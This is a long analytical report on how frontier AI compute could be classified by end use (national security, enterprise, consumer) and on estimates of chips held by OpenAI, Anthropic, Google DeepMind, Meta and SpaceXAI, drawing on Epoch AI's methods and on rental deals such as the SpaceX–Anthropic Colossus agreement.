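# Classifying Frontier AI Compute by End Use: National Security, Enterprise and Consumer

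## What it means to sort AI compute by purpose

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run artificial intelligence models. Analysts usually count it by the company that owns or rents the chips. Classifying it by end use means asking whether the computing ultimately serves the purposes of a state's armed forces and intelligence services, a business, or a private person. No official statistics appear to divide the compute of the leading AI companies this way, although governments may want to regulate or protect one kind of use without affecting the others.

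An AI developer might rent a cluster of chips from a cloud provider. On a single day, the developer's model could use that cluster to help a student with an essay, check a bank's software for errors and draft a contract for a defence ministry. The cluster could then be classified as consumer, enterprise or national security compute, and inspecting the building would not show which category is right.

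The case is close to ordinary practice. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that US Defense Department staff gained access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable commercial model, eight weeks after commercial customers did. The department's platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million active users. Google runs this service on its commercial cloud and separates government users by software rather than by building separate data centres. Palmer and Manfra (2022), in *Announcing Google Cloud support for Impact Level 5 (IL5) workloads*, explained that this method isolates sensitive jobs while customers share the same infrastructure. Google Cloud lists 29 data centres as open to such defence work, including a machine learning hub that is also open to the public.

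### Chips, training and inference

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the rating of Nvidia's H100, 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e.

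Training is the computation that creates or changes a model, and inference is the computation that runs a finished model to answer requests. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also need a lot of compute for research and development (R&D) before they serve any outside customer. Training the released models is a small part of this R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs for its released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which developers make by running a model and saving its output. Making synthetic data is technically inference, so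 a figure for inference may include compute that serves no customer.

### Five questions about one cluster

Much of the confusion about who "has" AI compute comes from treating five questions as one. The table lists the answers for GenAI.mil and for the data centre Colossus 1. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1's capacity to the AI developer Anthropic.

| Question | Colossus 1 | GenAI.mil (Gemini) |
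|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | SpaceX | Google |
| Who operates them? | SpaceX, as far as the announcement shows | Google |
| Who rents them? | Anthropic | Nobody: the department buys access to a model |
| Whose model runs on them? | Anthropic's Claude | Google's Gemini |
| Whose purpose is finally served? | Claude's users, including individual subscribers | Defence staff, for work from recruiting to contracting |

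Ownership is the best documented of the five but nearly the least useful for classifying compute by purpose. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and most of them rent capacity to others on a large scale. Epoch AI also notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. Ownership itself can be unclear, because outside investors may hold part of a data centre through a joint venture.

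The renter and the maker of the model can also be different companies. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on capacity that OpenAI does not control and cannot move to research. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity might equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Whether it counts as "OpenAI compute" depends on the question being asked.

Owners, operators, renters and model developers normally have contracts with one another, and an outsider may be able to reconstruct some of these from accounts and announcements. The final purpose of the compute is harder to determine. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the new capacity would directly help subscribers to its Pro and Max plans, which individuals can buy. But the same announcement raised those subscribers' limits on Claude Code, a programming tool, and Axios' *Anthropic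 will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) described the deal in the context of unmet demand from developers. A Pro subscriber may be a hobbyist or someone writing code for an employer.

### Three categories and their doubtful members

National security compute serves military and intelligence missions. The clear members are systems that analyse intelligence, support the command of forces or form part of a weapon. US law has drawn this line by function for decades. The United States Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023) covers federal information systems whose function, operation or use involves one of the following:

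- intelligence activities;
- cryptologic activities related to national security;
- command and control of military forces;
- equipment integral to a weapon or weapons system;
- a role critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

The last ground excludes routine administration, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. Processing soldiers' pay therefore does not count as national security use merely because an army does it.

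By that standard, much of the visible activity on GenAI.mil looks doubtful as national security use. Nextgov reported that one user at Navy Recruiting Command built a database to manage personnel and accounts, and that a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency drafted statements of work. Google Cloud (2025) had advertised the service for onboarding staff, administrative tasks and contracting. Other users may be doing work closer to a military mission. The platform's security authorisation does not distinguish between these kinds of work, because it covers information about national security systems as well as other sensitive unclassified data. Counting all of GenAI.mil as national security would overstate the category, while leaving it out entirely would probably understate it.

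Government use covers more than national security. It includes the tax office, the city council and the public hospital, and even a defence ministry does a lot of ordinary office work. Private companies' clusters can also count as national security compute, because a definition published by NIST, the US standards agency, includes systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. State backing is a poor guide to whether compute serves national security. "Sovereign AI" projects, which non-US governments support in the national interest, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of them, and anyone may be using them.

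Enterprise compute serves the work of an organisation. A bank's use of a model to write software or handle internal requests clearly fits. The bank's public chatbot is harder to classify because the bank pays for it and sets its task, but individual customers ask the questions and read the replies. If there are only three categories, civil government fits best under enterprise, and Anthropic names government among the regulated industries of its "enterprise customers".

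Consumer compute serves people in their private lives, such as a student working on an essay or someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. An employee who does office work on a personal account has a consumer subscription, but the purpose is enterprise use. A recommender system, which chooses the posts and advertisements a person sees, serves both that person and the advertiser with the same computation.

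In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) distinguish enterprise, consumer, government and internal markets. Their government market covers local, state and federal bodies, so it includes both a defence ministry's weapons software and a town's service for residents. They describe government uses as generally similar to those of enterprises, apart from the state's powers of force. They separate the markets because they expect customers in each to demand different levels of safety, and they focus on how companies earn money. Sorting compute is a somewhat different exercise, because a free user of a chatbot can consume a good deal of compute and bring in very little revenue.

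The fourth CNAS market, internal use, covers uses that the division into national security, enterprise and consumer leaves out. A company's own coding agents and ad-targeting models, for example, have no outside buyer. Gertz and Kilcrease also include a developer's work on its next model and hypothetical cases such as a laboratory that keeps a stock-picking model to itself. The category thus combines advertising models, which already affect what people see, with experiments on future models, which have no outside users yet and may never have any.

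R&D is also hard to fit into the three categories because one training run can produce the model that later serves the student, the bank and the ministry, and nobody knows at the time of the run in what proportions. An accountant could divide the cost among later users, but the result would depend on the rule chosen. The amounts are too large to ignore. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It seems better to give R&D and internal use their own rows in any table than to force them into the three categories.

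### A share of what?

A claim that 60% of a developer's compute serves consumers could refer to installed chips, electrical power, chip-hours (one chip reserved for one hour), tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or revenue. The percentage can differ widely between these measures, even for the same company in the same month.

Let *h* be the chip-hours spent on a category of users, *r* the tokens produced per chip-hour and *p* the revenue per token. The category's tokens are *h* × *r* and its revenue is *h* × *r* × *p*. Its share is the same in all three units only if *r* and *p* have the same averages for this category as for the rest. They rarely do, because small models produce more tokens per chip-hour than large ones and many consumers pay nothing.

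A hypothetical developer devotes 60 chip-hours to consumers and 40 to businesses. Consumers use a smaller model that yields four times as many tokens per chip-hour, and businesses pay ten times as much per token. Consumers then account for 60% of chip-hours, 86% of tokens and 38% of revenue. Gertz and Kilcrease cite a forecast that enterprises will bring OpenAI around 40% of its revenue by 2030, but because shares of revenue and compute can differ this much, the forecast does not show what share of OpenAI's chips will serve enterprises.

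Measures of hardware also give different results. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but a leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at the end of that year at roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's median estimates put the ratio at about 68% in H100 equivalents. Cheaper or less power-efficient chips, accounting differences, or possible bias on OpenAI's part could explain part of the gap.

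Power figures are also ambiguous, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. H100e is a more uniform unit, but it measures theoretical peak arithmetic performance, not how busy the chips are or how well they suit a given job. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

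A company's share of AI compute also depends on which total is used. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but delivery and installation take time, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount in operation at 12 to 16 million. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e are about 9% of the compute sold and 11% to 15% of the compute in operation.

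Compute use accumulates over time, so estimating it from capacity on a single date can also mislead. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the average over the year was about 1.1 gigawatts, so multiplying the December figure by twelve months would overstate the year's available capacity by around two-thirds. This may also explain some of the mismatch between Anthropic's spending and its power, if much of its new capacity arrived late in the year.

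A chip has an end use only while it is running a job, though it has an owner even when idle. On a shared cloud, the next job may come from a different kind of customer. A snapshot can therefore show how much capacity a provider has reserved for defence or for consumers, but measuring actual use requires counting the chip-hours each used over a period.

### Why a government might want the split

The choice of unit depends on what the figures are for. A legislature that wanted stricter rules for riskier uses would need to know which services fall into each category and how heavily people use them. A customer-based count would leave out companies' internal use of models. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend requiring companies to disclose certain severe risks to the government, particularly from such internal use, where the public may never see the models.

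A government trying to keep hospitals or military command running during an emergency compute shortage would need to know how much capacity is currently installed and who could reassign it within hours. Last year's revenue would not help, and neither would the name of the model's developer if a cloud company controlled the machines.

Export officials deciding on a shipment of chips have to judge how the chips will be used. Installed capacity and the buyer's stated purpose are natural starting points, but a cluster bought for a consumer service could later run military work.

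Public accountability depends mostly on totals over time. Citizens might reasonably ask how much of the computing built in their region, which uses land and electricity, serves the armed forces, businesses or the general public. Annual chip-hours or energy use would come closest to answering that, provided R&D is reported separately.

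## Tracing rented chips from cloud providers to AI developers

Chip makers report their revenue every quarter, but hardly any company reports who uses its chips, so a count of compute by purpose has to start from sales. Epoch AI (2026) estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold, then which companies own them, and finally how much capacity each leading developer has available. It does not trace that capacity to the developers' customers or estimate how much of it sits idle.

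### From sales to owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the first stage, which combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and press coverage. Assigning the chips to owners takes more judgement. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, regularly discloses the combined share of its data centre revenue that comes from its largest customers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, that share was around half in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide it between companies, then compares the results for Microsoft and Meta with each company's capital spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta and 9% each to Amazon and Google. It assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, which developed them for their own data centres.

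Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers, so its direct customer may only assemble the machines. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's percentages already reflect the companies that buy the servers from these manufacturers. When a cloud company rents chips to a developer, Epoch AI counts the cloud company as the owner, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures.

Some of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were still in storage, in transit or awaiting installation. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, disclosed in 2025 that hardware took about three months after delivery to start earning money, and later that year cut the time to weeks. The full delay between sale and use may be longer, because a chip maker can record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips. With a delay of one quarter, the stock running at the end of December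 is what had been sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. This is a fifth below the December total because sales were growing so fast. With a delay of two quarters, Epoch AI gets about 12 million.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to its chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its total capacity over several years. It reported 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power for the end of 2025. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI has to decide whether the figure covers only the computing equipment, known as IT power, or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability to IT power. In the other 10% of cases, it divides the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7 to remove the power used by the rest of the facility.

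They then allow for rounding, since 1.9 GW could stand for anything from 1.85 to 1.95 GW, and for mistakes in OpenAI's own count. The adjusted median is 1,950 megawatts (MW) of IT power, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

The remaining step is to estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia chips and reportedly rents most of them on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for years. The researchers therefore assume that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, shifted by an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters. The mix matters because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e with H100s or 1,210 H100e with GB200s.

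OpenAI's 1,950 MW would have corresponded to 1.34 million H100e if its fleet had been all H100s, or 2.36 million if it had been all GB200s. The assumed mix gives a median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate OpenAI's annualized spending rate at the end of 2025, then divided it by the hourly price of one H100e and by the 8,760 hours in a year. The result was 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the estimate from power, with a wider interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

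The two estimates for 2025 are not fully independent, so their agreement is a little less impressive than it looks. In its earlier newsletter, Epoch AI read OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because that fit its price-based estimate better. Neither figure seems to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, so both probably have the same gap.

Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words. Nvidia evidently has some information about who rents computing from its customers, but it has not published how much capacity this company used.

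### Anthropic's total rests on a competitor's memo

In the leaked memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI was estimating a rival's capacity from outside, Epoch AI uses a wide interval of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power fed Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly 750 H100e per megawatt, and the rest fed Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 980. Multiplying the blended figure of 865 by a median capacity of 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

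The chip mix has a fairly small effect on this result. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the total by 15%. By contrast, an error in the memo's power figure changes the total proportionally.

Evidence from data centers provides some support that does not depend on OpenAI. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. The researchers estimate that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably also had most or all of an Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. Together the two sites could account for around half of the estimated total, and Anthropic was renting other chips from both Amazon and Google.

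Newer financial data also makes the power figure more plausible, even though Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was relatively low, at $6.8 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. If the annual figure is right and covers the same costs, about two-thirds of the spending fell in the second half, so capacity at the end of December was well above the year's average.

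For the end of 2024, Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic and estimated its compute from spending alone. It estimated an annual spending rate of $3.58 billion and a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives about 209,000 H100e. The price is a guess, ranging from $1.50 to $2.50, because Anthropic's contracts are private and its Trainium and TPU chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

### Five developers and everyone else

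The table lists Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025, published in September 2026. The totals for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend on rough guesses about each lab's share of its parent company's fleet.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Assumed share of Google's chips |
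| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power capacity in OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

The documentation for the same estimates lists 635,000 for SpaceXAI, a difference too small to matter here. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million running if installation takes one quarter, or 51% of the 12 million running if it takes two.

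The second percentage is somewhat too high. The medians for the Google and Meta laboratories already assume a delay of about one quarter, with 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's in operation. If the delay is about two quarters, the longest Epoch AI considers, those shares fall to roughly 55% and 62%. The two laboratories then also have less compute, and the combined share of the five comes to about 47%. This fits Epoch AI's May 2026 judgement that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, although the intervals are wide enough that the true share could be a little over half.

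That leaves roughly 6 to 10 million H100e. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of the remainder, but suggests several likely users:

- smaller developers of language models;
- companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download and run;
- systems that generate images, video or sound;
- biology and robotics;
- recommender systems.

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that might add up to another 5% of the world total. A list of well-known laboratories would miss about half of the running compute or more, including any that an armed force or a contractor bought directly. For a classification by end use, this gap is a bigger problem than the error in any one developer's figure.

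### Chips that pass through several hands

Some rented chips pass through another company between the owner and the developer, which the estimates so far do not account for. CoreWeave disclosed that an unnamed "Customer A" supplied 72% of its revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI is almost certain that this was Microsoft. Microsoft passes some rented capacity on to its own customers and is one of OpenAI's main suppliers. OpenAI also has its own contracts with CoreWeave, so a chip in a CoreWeave building could reach OpenAI directly or through Microsoft. Adding up the compute reported by all three companies could therefore count the same chip three times.

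Google rents chips both to and from other companies. It rents TPUs to Anthropic and has agreed to rent out capacity to Meta, and it has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Analysts can therefore no longer assume that Google owns the chips it supplies to a customer, and knowing that SpaceX owns a chip does not show which AI company is using it.

Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon sells Claude to businesses through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on Amazon's chips and cloud infrastructure. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with it.

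When a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the bank is Amazon's customer, but Anthropic pays for the compute, and Epoch AI counts the chips towards Anthropic's total. If the bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft for the same work, Microsoft pays for the compute, and Epoch AI does not count the chips towards OpenAI's total.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recorded revenue from cloud sales differently. If a cloud company sells $100 of model use, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only its own share, $20. Epoch AI follows each company's practice and estimates that the choice of method could change either company's total by 10% to 25%. OpenAI has complained about the difference, calculating that its own accounting rules would have cut Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 from $30 billion to about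 $22 billion.

For Anthropic, the size of this hosted compute has to be estimated from payments. Cloud companies reportedly received $360 million as their share of Claude sales in 2025. Epoch AI thinks this share was 20% to 40% of what customers paid, which would put the sales at $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. It settles on roughly $1 billion and infers that hosted use took about a tenth of Anthropic's compute. The estimate for OpenAI is even less certain. In May, Epoch AI put the upper bound for Microsoft's hosting at half of OpenAI's own fleet, but in later documentation it put the bound at a quarter.

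Anthropic's total is 68% of OpenAI's, but the two totals differ in how they count hosted compute. Excluding it from both would lower the ratio to about 61%. Including it in both, at the high estimate of a quarter for OpenAI, would lower the ratio to about 55%.

OpenAI's revenue has since become a worse guide to how much its models are used. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of what Microsoft earns from hosting OpenAI's models. Microsoft's customers could now use the models more without adding to OpenAI's revenue, so an analyst can no longer estimate their use from that revenue.

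### When the tenant changes and the owner does not

Even a building with one owner and one user can be misclassified, because the user may leave. xAI built Colossus 1, near Memphis, to train and run its own models, and Epoch AI assumes that xAI was its only user until the rental to Anthropic in May 2026. By then, SpaceX had acquired xAI, and the site contained more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e.

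SpaceX still owned the chips, so a table of owners would show no change, but a table of users would list them under Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI. The chips equalled nearly half of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 and almost a quarter of Anthropic's. The model served from the building also changed from Grok to Claude, so the customers changed too.

The companies soon extended the arrangement to part of a second site, Colossus 2. In the prospectus for its public share sale, SpaceX stated that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The total in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) assumes the full three years, but either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) that under these early terms either company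 could have left by the beginning of November 2026.

IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes further agreements and amendments between May and October. Anthropic disclosed that it might spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026. Neither company can now give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other. The contracts extend into 2029, but they guarantee Anthropic as the user only until spring 2027.

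SpaceX's accounts alone would not have revealed all this. Its filing for the third quarter of 2026 attributed 34.5% of its revenue to "Customer B", and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this was Anthropic. Anyone keeping a register of who uses which chips would have needed both companies' filings and would have had to revise the entry several times in six months.

### Newer figures for 2026

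Epoch AI's estimates of compute use, released on 3 September 2026, run only to the end of 2025. Later reports point to very fast growth, though none gives a comparable breakdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans expected it to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and said it aimed to double that in 2027. At the efficiency estimated for Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 3.5 GW would power about 3 million H100e, and newer chips would raise that figure. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that he expected its compute bill for 2026 to reach $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025.

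Contracts are a poor guide to how much capacity is already running. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Information, puts the capacity in Anthropic's agreements over eleven months at 14.8 GW, about four times what the company expected to have in 2026. Some announcements do not describe contracts at all. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports Elon Musk's remark in November that Anthropic would probably want another 10 GW from SpaceX, but Anthropic has not announced such an agreement. SpaceX's total capacity at the end of September was 1.7 GW.

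Estimating the number of chips from spending has also become harder. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to rent 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI counts as about 280,000 H100e. That is roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year contracts in August 2025. Applying the 2025 prices to this deal would overestimate the number of chips by a factor of about three.

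Anthropic's accounts now raise the same difficulty. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, equal to more than half of what it spent on all compute in the first six months of the year. Short-term capacity typically costs more per unit, as Tom's Hardware notes, so Anthropic's compute bill has probably grown faster than the number of chips it pays for.

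Anthropic is also starting to lease chips directly, as well as renting them through cloud providers. It has agreed to lease TPUs from Broadcom, which makes them with Google, for about $161 billion over five-year terms, and Tom's Hardware reports that some of this capacity came online in 2026. IBTimes UK describes a wider strategy in which Anthropic leases chips directly and other companies operate the data centres. Until now, analysts could assume that TPUs belonged to Google. Epoch AI plans to revisit that assumption for later quarters.

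## Dividing compute inside Google, Meta and other platform companies

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their chips under contracts that are partly visible in other companies' accounts. The platform companies Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, run large consumer services on them, and decide internally how much of that compute their AI laboratories receive. They publish very little about those decisions.

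Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Alphabet and Google, has given one of the few figures for how a platform company divides its compute. In February, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), she said that "just over half" of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2026. In a conference transcript that Alphabet (2026) published in March, she said "approximately half or just over half".

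Both remarks were forecasts, and neither specified a unit. Epoch AI notes that the split could refer to electrical power, dollars or raw computing capacity. It also uses 50% for 2025, citing a press report of what Ashkenazi told a Morgan Stanley conference. That figure is secondhand and describes what Google expected to allocate. The transcript of the March 2026 conference gives a figure only for 2026.

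Cloud's share of Google's compute could depend a good deal on whether it is measured in dollars or computing capacity. Ashkenazi said that Google's own teams mainly use its TPUs, while Cloud customers can choose between TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that Epoch AI cites, estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per chip-hour to own and run than an Nvidia GB200 with a similar rated speed. If Cloud used only GB200s and the rest of Google used only TPUv7s, an equal split in dollars would give Cloud 36% of the computing capacity. The real difference must be smaller, because Cloud also rents out TPUs.

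### What Google counts as Cloud

Google Cloud rents out TPUs and GPUs, sells businesses and developers access to the Gemini models, and provides security, data analysis and office software. Much of this is enterprise use, but customers can use rented chips for almost anything. Anthropic could use its rented TPUs to train its next model or to answer questions from consumer subscribers, and Google would count both as Cloud. Chief executive Sundar Pichai named an AI developer, a trading firm and a robot maker among the customers for TPUs on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Cloud presumably also includes some national security compute, since GenAI.mil runs on it.

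The other half includes the Gemini app, AI answers in Google Search and YouTube recommendations, which mostly serve consumers. It also includes research at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and probably computing for Waymo's driverless cars. Google's employees also use AI. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, citing Digit, reports that the Chrome, advertising and Search teams used the model Gemini 4 Argon to ship 35% more code.

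It is unclear which half includes this internal use. Ashkenazi's finance department has an AI agent that manages Alphabet's cash, and she said that Alphabet develops such tools with Cloud or borrows Cloud's own. She also noted that some people may choose a paid tier of the Gemini app for business, so the app is not purely a consumer service.

### Estimating Google DeepMind's share

Epoch AI includes two kinds of work in DeepMind's compute: the laboratory's R&D and the running of its models for any user. DeepMind therefore has compute both inside and outside Cloud. Let *F* be Google's running fleet, *c* Cloud's share of it, *a* DeepMind's share of the compute inside Cloud, and *b* its share of the compute outside Cloud. Then:

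DeepMind's compute = *F* × [*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*]

The medians are 0.50 for *c*, 0.35 for *a* and 0.57 for *b*, so DeepMind's share is 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46. The median for *F* is 3.42 million H100e, after an allowance for chips that Google has bought but not yet installed. This gives DeepMind about 1.57 million H100e. The published median is slightly higher, at 1.58 million, because Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with values drawn from a range for each input.

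The same medians split the whole fleet into four parts:

| Part of Google's fleet | Share | H100e | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, DeepMind's models | 17.5% | 0.60 million | Gemini for businesses and developers |
| Cloud, everything else | 32.5% | 1.11 million | Chips rented to other companies, other developers' models |
| Outside Cloud, DeepMind | 28.5% | 0.97 million | DeepMind's R&D, the Gemini app, AI answers in Search |
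| Outside Cloud, everything else | 21.5% | 0.74 million | Advertising, recommendations, maps, translation, driverless cars |

The first row comes closest to enterprise compute, although it includes government customers. The third combines R&D with consumer services, so even a perfect estimate of DeepMind's total compute would leave much of it unassigned to an end use.

Only *c* comes from the company, and Epoch AI gives it a range of 45% to 55%. The other two shares are largely judgement, with 90% intervals of 20% to 61% for *a* and 40% to 81% for *b*. Together, these estimates put DeepMind's share of Google's running compute between 32% and 67%.

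To estimate *a*, Epoch AI compares Google with its competitors. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimates that Anthropic leads the enterprise AI market, followed by OpenAI and then Google. Epoch AI accepts this order, though not the exact percentages. Anthropic probably had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference at the end of 2025, so Google's enterprise inference probably used less than that too. Cloud had roughly 1.6 to 2 million H100e in total, which suggests that *a* is below one half. The argument is fairly loose, because Google could sell less than Anthropic and still use more compute if it ran larger models or charged less per token.

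The main financial evidence for *b* is an expense that Alphabet calls "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025. Most of it went to shared AI research, but it also covers philanthropy and some legal costs. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on R&D that year, including around $8 billion on compute, which Epoch AI equates to about 900,000 H100e. Google probably pays less than $1 per H100e-hour, because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. If half of the Alphabet-level spending went to compute, DeepMind's R&D alone would have used more than 1 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks this estimate may be too high and does not use it directly in its model.

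It is also hard to reconcile with the table, where 0.97 million H100e have to cover both DeepMind's R&D and all consumer use of Gemini. Alphabet said on its call that the Gemini app had about 750 million monthly users by then. Either DeepMind's R&D used well under 1 million H100e, or its share of compute outside Cloud was above 57%.

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute. If Cloud takes half, only about 10% would be left for Search, YouTube, advertising and the Gemini app. Epoch AI notes the conflict between the two figures but cannot resolve it. One of them may be wrong, or they may use different units.

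Pichai's account supports the view that research gets a large share of Google's compute. Asked on the first-quarter call how he divides scarce capacity, he said he starts with what DeepMind needs to train frontier models, then considers long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. He gave no percentages. He also said Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

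A more exact figure for Cloud would hardly improve the estimate of DeepMind's share. With the other medians unchanged, raising *c* from 45% to 55% lowers that share by only two percentage points, and even the extreme 36% from the dollar example would raise it only to 49%. Moving either *a* or *b* across its range changes it by about 20 points. The most useful disclosure would be DeepMind's share of the whole fleet. If Alphabet would not publish that, disclosing *a* would help about as much as disclosing *b*. Classifying the compute by end use would also require separate figures for DeepMind's R&D and consumer inference.

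### Meta's laboratory and its recommenders

Meta did not have a comparable cloud business in 2025, so Epoch AI uses a simpler calculation. It estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e running at the end of the year and that its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), used 52% of them, or about 890,000. Epoch AI adds roughly 90,000 H100e that Meta may have been renting from cloud companies and, for simplicity, assigns them all to MSL.

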